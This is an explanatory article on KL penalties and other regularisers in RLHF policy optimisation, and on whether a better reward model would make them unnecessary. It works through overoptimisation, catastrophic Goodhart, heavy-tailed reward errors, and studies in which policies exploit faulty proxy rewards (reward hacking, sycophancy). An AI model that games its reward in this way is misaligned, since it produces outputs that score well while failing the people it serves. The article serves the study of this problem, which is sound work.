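# Would a good enough reward model make KL penalties and other regularisation unnecessary in policy optimisation?

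## The training objective, its regularisers and the question

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its actions with a number called the reward and making the actions that scored well more likely. Companies that build language models use it late in training, to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions or solves mathematics problems. Most training recipes also add regularisation, which is a term or limit that keeps the program close to its starting point, or close to what it was one update ago, or that keeps its choices varied. The best-known regulariser is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the program's output probabilities have moved from those of the model that training began with.

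Researchers disagree about what the KL penalty is for. Some think it limits the harm from optimising the reward model's score, which only imperfectly reflects what people want. A good enough reward model would then make the penalty redundant. Others think the penalty addresses problems in the optimisation itself, which relies on noisy samples and its own rough estimates. On this view, even a perfect reward model would not fix those problems.

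### Policies, rewards and values

A policy is the rule being trained, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation, or state. Rewards often arrive late. A chess program may get no reward for forty moves and then a 1 for a win or a 0 for a loss. Many algorithms therefore also learn a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from a state, or from taking a particular action in it. A chess position that brings no immediate reward can still have a high value, because wins tend to follow from it.

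An algorithm can learn such a function by running many episodes to the end and averaging the total rewards. It can also learn after every step, by moving its estimate V(s) for the situation s towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that gives later rewards less weight. Updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping, and temporal-difference learning does it from one step to the next. Bootstrapping needs much less experience, but an error in V(s′) can pass into V(s) even when every reward is correct. Learning is off-policy when the data come from a source other than the policy the algorithm is evaluating or improving, such as an older version of that policy or a log of human decisions.

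Bootstrapping errors are a serious problem in robotics and games but can be absent from single-turn training of language models, so there is no reason to expect one answer about regularisation to hold for both. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) treats training on single questions as a problem with one state, the prompt, and one action, the whole response, after which the episode ends. One can instead treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, in which case the next state is certain and the reward is zero until the last token. A value function serves here mainly as a baseline, the expected score against which the algorithm judges a response. GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has no learned value function and instead uses the average score of a group of responses, often about eight, sampled for each prompt.

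### Learning a reward from comparisons

For most of what people want from a chatbot, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one from people's choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and the recipe has kept its outline since. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide it into three phases:

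1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. The result usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref.
2. That model writes pairs of responses to the same prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. A reward model r learns to score responses so that the scores predict the marks.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy π, which starts as a copy of π_ref, to earn high scores from r.

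The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training fits the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the predicted probabilities, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it does not change the best policy in the last phase either.

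### The objective and its solution

The last phase does not maximise r alone. For each prompt x it maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the response y comes from the policy π. The KL divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x)·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the current policy, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under that policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and with natural logarithms it is measured in nats. The order of the two distributions matters. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this direction penalises the policy heavily for placing probability where the reference has little. In practice, the training program doesn't compute the full sum but samples a response, takes its log-probability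 under both models and subtracts.

The coefficient β sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each nat of divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences from the starting policy, so they sometimes set a target divergence instead of fixing β. They raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below.

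The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). Only the last term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best policy is the one that makes it zero: π = π*. In words, multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls the result the reward-tilted reference. A large β hardly tilts it at all, and a small one piles the probability onto the highest-scoring responses. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Penalised training reweights what the reference model could already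 produce.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The proxy reward, which is the score used in training, is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The scores for A and B match their true rewards, but C is a bad response with a true reward of −1. Perhaps C is long, confident and wrong, and the reward model was trained on almost no examples like it.

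At β = 1 the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference policy's probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.07, which become about 45%, 50% and 5% when rescaled to sum to 100%. The same arithmetic at other values of β gives the rest of the table.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0 |
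| β = 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| β = 0.7 | 34% | 58% | 8% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 2.00 | −1.00 | 4.59 |

As β falls down the table, the proxy reward keeps rising. The true reward rises at first, peaks at about 0.50 when β is a little below 0.7, and then drops well below its starting value. This is a very small example of overoptimisation, and the penalty clearly helps, because a developer who can see only the proxy column would get a much higher true reward at β = 1 than at β = 0.1.

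If C is instead given its true reward of −1, the probabilities of A, B and C at β = 1 are 47%, 53% and 0.2%, and the mean true reward is 0.53. At β = 0.1, B has 99.99%. As β goes to zero, B's probability approaches 100% and the mean reward approaches 1, the maximum for any policy. The divergence levels off at log(1/0.29), or 1.24 nats. With the reward corrected, the penalty at β = 1 gives no protection and lowers the mean reward by nearly half from that maximum.

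The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Under the exact solution, the rate at which mean reward grows with 1/β equals the variance of the reward, which cannot be negative. Lowering β therefore never lowers the reward that stands in the objective. If that reward is the true one, and if the optimiser really finds π*, a KL penalty can only cost true reward. Whatever use it still has must come from an optimiser that falls short of π*, or from a wish for something besides a high average score, such as variety. (At β near zero, B comes out every single time.)

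### Three regularisers that share a vocabulary

The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy that stays fixed during training. It therefore limits the total distance the policy can move before the penalty outweighs the gain in reward. Because the penalty is part of the objective, it changes which policy is best.

A trust region is part of the algorithm and measures distance from the policy just before the current update, so its reference point moves during training. PPO, the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, compares the probability of each sampled response under the new policy with its probability under the policy that generated it, and removes the incentive for large changes. It needs some such limit because, after the first update on a batch, the samples no longer come from the current policy. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch,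 so the later passes were mildly off-policy.

A limit on the size of each update, such as a trust region, does not change which policy is best under the training objective. If no update could raise the odds of response C by more than a fifth, about fifty updates could still raise its probability from 1% to 99%. A trust region therefore slows an optimiser's move towards an overrated response, but prevents it from getting there only if training stops first.

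An entropy bonus rewards spread. The entropy H(π) is −Σ π·log π, largest when all responses are equally likely and zero when one response has all the probability. It has no reference policy in it. Its relation to the KL penalty is exact:

−β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·H(π) + β·E[log π_ref(y|x)].

So a KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a term that favours responses that were likely under the reference. With the entropy bonus alone, the best policy is proportional to exp(r/β). For the faulty proxy reward at β = 1, that policy gives C a probability of 67%, compared with 5% under the KL penalty. Ignoring the reference would be worse still for a language model, because the entropy bonus would spread probability across all possible strings of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. An entropy bonus is part of the objective while it is in use, but developers who want it only to encourage exploration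 can reduce it to zero before training ends so that it doesn't change the final optimum.

The literature does not use these names consistently. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the penalty towards the reference policy as a trust-region penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) uses "trust-region problem" for maximising reward subject to a ceiling on divergence from the initial model. That problem is equivalent to the penalised one for a suitable β, but its region stays fixed around the initial model. The distinction matters because evidence that policies need small steps is not evidence that they need to stay close to the reference policy, or vice versa. The textbook does separate the objective from the algorithm, and calls PPO one approximate optimiser of the KL-regularised objective.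 One can run PPO with β = 0, or optimise the penalised objective with another algorithm. Practitioners have begun to treat the two constraints separately. Lambert reports that 2026 recipes for tool-using agents tend to drop the penalty towards the reference and to control drift from the policy that generated the samples.

### What a better reward would change

Researchers who use the KL penalty tend to give several reasons for it. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that it acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. They added that in their experiments on writing style it was also part of the task, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and relevant. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that the reward model is accurate only near its training distribution, and that without the penalty the policy would collapse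 onto single high-scoring answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives stability and limiting distribution shift as reasons.

A better reward model affects each of these reasons differently. Keeping the policy where the reward model is valid becomes unnecessary once the reward is valid everywhere. Wang and colleagues bluntly call the penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a bad proxy can do without improving the proxy. The penalty is also no longer needed for coherence, provided that the better reward scores coherence. Stability still seems to be a reason for regularisation, since a correct score doesn't make a noisy estimate less noisy. Variety is harder to deal with because it is a property of a set of responses, while the reward scores one response at a time, so even a perfect score for each response doesn't measure it.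 Some researchers think that staying close to the original distribution is a hack for preserving variety, and that variety should go into the reward. Others value the closeness for its own sake. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) takes the second position without much argument. Its theory assumes a ground-truth reward and still makes closeness to the starting model part of the goal.

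The question is whether regularisation compensates for a bad reward or helps an imperfect optimiser. Much of the disagreement arises because people don't say what they would count as a sufficiently good reward model, and they use the phrase for at least three different things.

In the weakest sense, a reward model is good enough if it ranks pairs of responses correctly on a test set, which is also the easiest sense for developers to measure. Among pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, the faulty proxy in the example ranks about 95% correctly, because C rarely appears. Yet the policy that maximises this proxy produces C every time. High accuracy on a test set therefore does not justify removing the penalty unless the test set contains the responses that optimisation will find.

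In a stronger sense, a good enough reward model is accurate on any response an unregularised policy may produce. Training changes which responses the policy produces and so, as Wang and colleagues put it, where the reward model has to extrapolate. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* calls this mismatch reward shift. Such a model need not be perfect. If its error never exceeds ε on any response the policy can produce, the true reward of the highest-scoring response is at most 2ε below that of the best response, because the model can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. Developers can pursue this accuracy by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run. On one of their summarisation datasets, people preferred the resulting policy to one trained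 with a frozen reward model 71% of the time. Retraining made no difference on the simpler style tasks.

In the strongest sense, a good enough reward model equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. A model that predicted labellers' preferences perfectly might still not meet this standard. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Their labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The labels were also noisy. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts.

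Knowing the reward function exactly does not by itself make regularisation unnecessary. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human judge with a sentiment classifier, so the reward was known by construction, but they still said that optimising it without a constraint would produce incoherent text. The classifier measured only sentiment, which was just part of what they wanted. Programmatic checks of mathematical answers come closer to the true reward, at least when a correct answer is all that is wanted.

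A reward model that equals the true reward is thus rare in practice, but assuming one is the right way to test the optimisation account. If regularisation still increases true reward under that assumption, the gain cannot come from correcting errors in the reward model.

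## Errors in the reward model and what a KL penalty does about them

A KL penalty can make up for a bad reward model only by keeping the policy near the reference policy, where the reward model is most reliable. How well this works depends on the kind of error. Some errors never require a penalty, however large they are, and a KL penalty does almost nothing against others.

### Noise unrelated to quality

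Suppose that a response's proxy reward is its true reward X plus noise Z that has nothing to do with X. A response with a very high score then probably owes some of it to luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response with score u is

E[X | X + Z = u] = E[X] + (u − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

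Only the fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of a gain in score is real, where X is the true reward and Z is the noise. If the noise has half the standard deviation of the true reward, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, so a response that scores ten points above average is really eight points better than average. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true reward, the fraction is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and the same response is really two points better.

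This fraction is always positive. A higher score still means a higher expected true reward, so noise of this kind wastes some of the optimiser's effort but cannot make the true reward fall. (The same inflation of the highest estimates does more harm in value learning, where the inflated number becomes a target for other estimates.)

In the exact solution from the previous section, the policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(u/β). This reweighting raises the mean score by s²/β and moves the policy s²/(2β²) nats from the reference, where s² = Var(X) + Var(Z) is the variance of the score. Moving K nats therefore raises the score by s·√(2K) and the true reward by (Var(X)/s)·√(2K). If Var(X) = 1 and K = 8 nats, the true reward rises by 4 without noise. With the milder noise, the score rises by 4.5 and the true reward by 3.6. With the stronger noise, the score rises by 8.9 and the true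 reward by only 1.8. In every case the true reward keeps rising as K grows, so loosening the penalty always helps, and a reward model can be mostly noise without needing a KL penalty.

### Where the true reward turns down

Gao and colleagues made overoptimisation measurable by replacing human labels, which were too expensive for the purpose, with labels from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs, optimised a policy against each proxy, and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

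They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n needs no training, and its divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n nats. With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted the gain in gold score with

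R(d) = d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

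Larger reward models gave a smaller b, so the peak came later and was higher. More training comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The peak came at almost the same KL divergence with a 6-billion-parameter policy as with a 1.2-billion-parameter one. These results fit the view that the reward model limits optimisation, but they don't give a number of nats that is safe in general, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

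Independent noise cannot make the curve turn downwards, so some other error must cause the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than people want.

Errors can also make optimisation fail without any such bias. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give a small example in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 get noise with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses get none. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward. However, only about one response in a billion has a true reward above 6, while a response with a true reward of 0 scores above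 6 about once in 740 times. Almost all the top scorers are therefore mediocre responses with lucky errors. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the responses above it approaches 1, whereas with independent normal noise it would grow without limit. This happens because the size of the error depends on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence of this kind explains the falling curves of Gao and colleagues.

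Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all their reinforcement-learning runs, but varied it in one set, where the policy and the reward model had 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made training level off at a smaller divergence from the starting policy, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same as in the run without a penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they left most of PPO's at their defaults. They also note that PPO itself limits the size of its updates, which slows the drift from the starting policy.

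The experiment supports the reward-error account. Limiting the divergence protected the gold score, but a developer who could measure the true reward during training could have protected it equally well by stopping at the peak. And if the KL penalty had also helped PPO to optimise, the penalised runs should have reached higher gold scores than the unpenalised runs at the same divergence, but they didn't. The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is also learned, so it cannot reveal errors that come from a mismatch between people's labels and what they want.

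### How much more data helps

With enough training data, the reward model might improve until the peak is so far out that no limit is needed, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that this happens extremely slowly. In its theory, the best achievable gain in true reward grows like √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

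The analysis models the responses as a large collection whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Someone picks M pairs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards, and the policy then uses the results to choose a relevant response. A policy within K nats of one that ignores the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), the same expression as for noiseless selection above.

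The data impose a separate ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. For all other responses, the best guess is the average reward. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of about 2pM responses, which has an expected advantage over the average of at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two ceilings applies. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy for which an optimised policy comes within a constant factor of this bound, and show that the same scaling holds when the labels are noisy.

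They advise increasing K in step with log(pM). Since log 10 is 2.3, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M from 3.21 to 3.55, so the achievable gain grows by about 11%. A policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt is much further from the reference policy. Its distance is log(1/q) nats, where q is the answer's probability under the reference. For an answer of 200 tokens to which the reference gives an average probability of 0.6 per token, that is about 100 nats. By the same rule, a K that large would require at least e^100 comparisons, or about 10^43.

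If the theory's assumptions hold, collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't let us drop the limit, but the theory leaves out some things that could help. It assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison between two answers gives no information about a third, whereas real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. It also assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the rewards, which excludes collecting new comparisons on whatever the policy has learned to produce.

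The theorem also doesn't fully support the advice, because it limits the gain without showing that further optimisation causes a loss. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons. Any rise in this proxy is on average an equal rise in true reward, so a policy with an unlimited KL budget stops gaining but loses nothing. A KL limit becomes necessary when the reward model gives high scores to responses it has little evidence about. Training reward models to give such responses lower scores is therefore a possible alternative to the KL penalty.

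Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the peak gold score as they varied n in best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak score, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Growth is clearly slow and logarithmic, but the results for the smallest proxy are not enough to tell whether it follows √log M or log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better than the alternatives.

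The researchers got similar results when they replaced best-of-n with direct reweighting of the sampled responses, an idealised form of KL-penalised training. They didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning. Best-of-8,192 also moves only about 8 nats from the reference policy, so the experiments don't cover the distances that long training runs can reach.

Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training looks much more promising. Gao and colleagues calculate what their fitted curve implies if developers split a run of total distance d into k rounds and train a fresh reward model on the current policy's responses before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

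R(d) = d·(a − b·log d + b·log k).

This curve's peak is *k* times as high as before and occurs at *k* times the previous value of *d*, so four rounds would allow sixteen times the divergence. By the rule of Aouad and colleagues, collecting the same four batches of comparisons before training would allow only log 4, or about 1.4, extra nats. The two calculations rest on different assumptions, and Gao and colleagues expect theirs to break down when the rounds become very short. Still, both fit the common-sense view that comparisons are most useful when they cover the current policy's outputs. However, fresh comparisons do not reduce the part of the error that acts like independent noise, which shows up in *a*.

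### Rare, enormous errors

KL divergence is an average over the new policy's responses, so a change that affects one response in a thousand adds little to the penalty, even if it makes that response a billion times more likely. Kwa and colleagues show that this can make the penalty useless when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than e^(−ct) for every c > 0.

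Suppose that under the reference policy a score above t has probability 1/t³, so scores above 10,000 occur once in a trillion responses. Suppose a new policy produces such scores once in a thousand responses and otherwise copies the reference. Its mean score is at least 10 points higher, and its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.001 × log(10⁹), or 0.02 nats. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, the mean still rises by at least 10 points, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail such as e^(−t), each of these changes would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

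The general proof uses the same construction, giving scores above t a total probability of c/t. This raises the mean by at least about c, and the KL divergence is at most roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(score > t)). For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows. Since c can be arbitrarily large, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no divergence. For a light-tailed reward, a small divergence allows only a small gain. If the true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore get a very high proxy reward with a true reward no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

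The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. An algorithm has to sample an extreme response before it can reinforce it, and a score of 10,000 among scores near zero would be easy to spot in the logs. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed β, the KL divergence and the reward both grow large during training. They are more worried about setups that hold the divergence at a target value, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did. With the divergence fixed, a policy can raise its score by making its rare errors more extreme, and its ordinary responses may get worse as a result.

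Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of a true reward that has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound as β goes to zero. This extends the calculation for normal noise, and again implies that developers do best by loosening the KL penalty as far as they can when errors are light-tailed and independent. The penalty may not help if errors are heavy-tailed. It is most useful between these two cases, where errors are moderate in size but fall mainly on bad or mediocre responses, like response C in the previous section.

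Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice using two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and, for Starling, also 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were hard to classify. They then used an adversarial search algorithm to find sequences that Starling scored highly. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. The tails therefore appear light, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences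 and a stronger one might find worse cases. A light-tailed score also doesn't rule out errors that depend on quality.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also regard common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with GRPO and judged the results with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the relation between reward and divergence became unstable, and the stronger model's score no longer rose steadily with the proxy score.

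A penalty based on Rényi divergence gave smoother results. The Rényi divergence of order α is log(E[(π/π_ref)^(α−1)])/(α − 1), where the average is over the new policy's responses, and it approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. A few huge ratios dominate the Rényi divergence because it takes the average before the logarithm. The policy that scores above 10,000 once in a thousand responses is 0.02 nats from the reference in KL divergence but 13.8 nats in Rényi divergence of order 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. They kept β at 1 in all these runs, so the experiments don't show whether a stronger KL penalty would have worked as well.

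A simpler precaution is to bound the reward. A programmatic check that returns 0 or 1 cannot have a heavy tail, and neither can a reward model whose output passes through a sigmoid. But Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding can itself introduce an error. For example, a trading program with capped rewards is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Small average error and large drift

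The usual test of a reward model measures its average error on responses from the reference policy. How well this predicts the error under another policy depends on how far that policy has moved from the reference. The natural measure of this distance is the χ² divergence, χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* bounds the average error under the new policy by √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error on the responses that trained the reward model.

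The three-response example from the previous section reaches this bound exactly. Its proxy overrates response C by 3 points, and the reference policy produces C 1% of the time, so the root-mean-square error is 3 × √0.01, or 0.3. For a policy that always produces C, 1 + χ² is 1/0.01 = 100, and the factor is its square root, 10. The bound is therefore 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, which equals the proxy's error on C.

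A policy that keeps only a fraction q of the reference policy's responses, measured by probability, has a KL divergence of log(1/q) and a χ² divergence of 1/q − 1. A policy that moves K nats this way can therefore magnify the root-mean-square error by e^(K/2). The mean squared error has to fall tenfold for every 2.3 nats to keep the bound constant. If the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/M, as in many simple estimation problems, every 2.3 nats requires ten times as much data, which is the same relationship between data and divergence that Aouad and colleagues found.

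*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an evaluation would almost certainly miss the problem. Every good output has a true reward and a proxy reward of 0. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1, but the proxy scores them above the good ones. If the proxy gives them +1 and one in a thousand of the base model's outputs is bad, the mean squared error is only 0.004, and a random sample of 100 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no bad ones. Yet at β = 0.1, the policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective produces bad outputs 96% of the time.

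Labelling more samples from the base model is an inefficient way to find such errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead label samples from a distribution that covers the outputs optimisation might lead to. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the proxy with these labels reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with labels on base model samples did not.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this kind of reasoning into a rule for how much regularisation a proxy needs. They measure its quality by the correlation r between the proxy reward R̃ and the true reward R on the states and actions that a base policy visits. Write J for a policy's average reward and σ for the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. Then for any policy π that goes only where the base policy sometimes goes,

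(J(π, R) − J(π_base, R))/σ_R ≥ (1/r)·[ (J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃))/σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ].

The left side is the true improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations. The right side is the improvement in proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from that policy. If the right side is positive, the true reward must have improved. The bound leads to the objective of maximising J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_R̃·√(1 − r²).

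In the three-response example, the correlation is 0.80, even though the response the proxy scores highest has the lowest true reward. For the policy at β = 1, the bound guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.28 standard deviations, and the actual improvement is 0.38. For the policy that always produces C, the right side of the bound is negative, so it guarantees no improvement, and the true reward falls by 2.7 standard deviations.

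The coefficient λ goes to zero as r approaches 1, so a perfect proxy needs no regularisation. λ falls slowly, though, as the next table shows. The third column gives the largest χ² at which a gain of two standard deviations in proxy reward still guarantees that the true reward has not fallen. The last column converts this into KL divergence for a policy that keeps only a fraction of the base policy's responses.

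| Correlation r | λ/σ_R̃ = √(1 − r²) | Largest safe χ² | The same in nats of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 21 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 201 | 5.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 2,001 | 7.6 |

The last three rows are again about 2.3 nats apart, because each step makes 1 − r² about ten times smaller. A correlation of 0.999 would be extraordinary for a model of human preferences, but in this example it would guarantee nothing beyond 7.6 nats. These guarantees are for the worst case, so a policy that moves further from the base policy may still do well. Even r = 1 guarantees nothing about responses that the base policy never produces.

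A χ² penalty is harsher than a KL penalty on rare responses, because KL uses the logarithm of the probability ratio while χ² uses the ratio itself. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) similarly argues that, for methods that learn directly from a fixed set of comparisons, KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overoptimisation when the data cover the possible responses poorly. It proposes a χ² penalty instead.

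Laidlaw and colleagues measure divergence over both the states a policy visits and the actions it takes there. In a long task, small changes in each action can lead to very different situations. Suppose a driving program has a 0.1% chance per step of leaving the road, and training raises this to 1%. The divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.014 nats per step, but over 100 steps the chance of leaving the road rises from 10% to 63%. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy which usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that limits on action distributions cannot in general guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response, including states in the measure makes no difference, because the policy does not influence the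 prompt.

They tested the idea in five environments, each with a proxy that correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The next table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL on actions | Proxy, χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
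|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy made every policy worse than the one it started from. A penalty prevented this almost completely, but it couldn't replace a correct reward. In the pandemic simulation, the χ² penalty recovered only 11% of the difference between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. The proxy there leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and staying close to the base policy doesn't supply that information. Choosing the best coefficient also takes some knowledge of the true reward, so the penalised columns somewhat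 overstate how well a penalty would work in practice.

The gridworld is an exception, because policies trained there on a faulty proxy with a χ² penalty did better than policies trained on the true reward. The true reward has no errors to exploit, so the optimiser must have missed a better policy, and staying near the base policy may have helped it to find one. This is a single toy environment, but it shows how regularisation can be useful for reasons unrelated to the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train the chatbot on the "true" reward because it was itself a large reward model, which they found a policy could also exploit with enough optimisation.

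### How good the reward model would have to be

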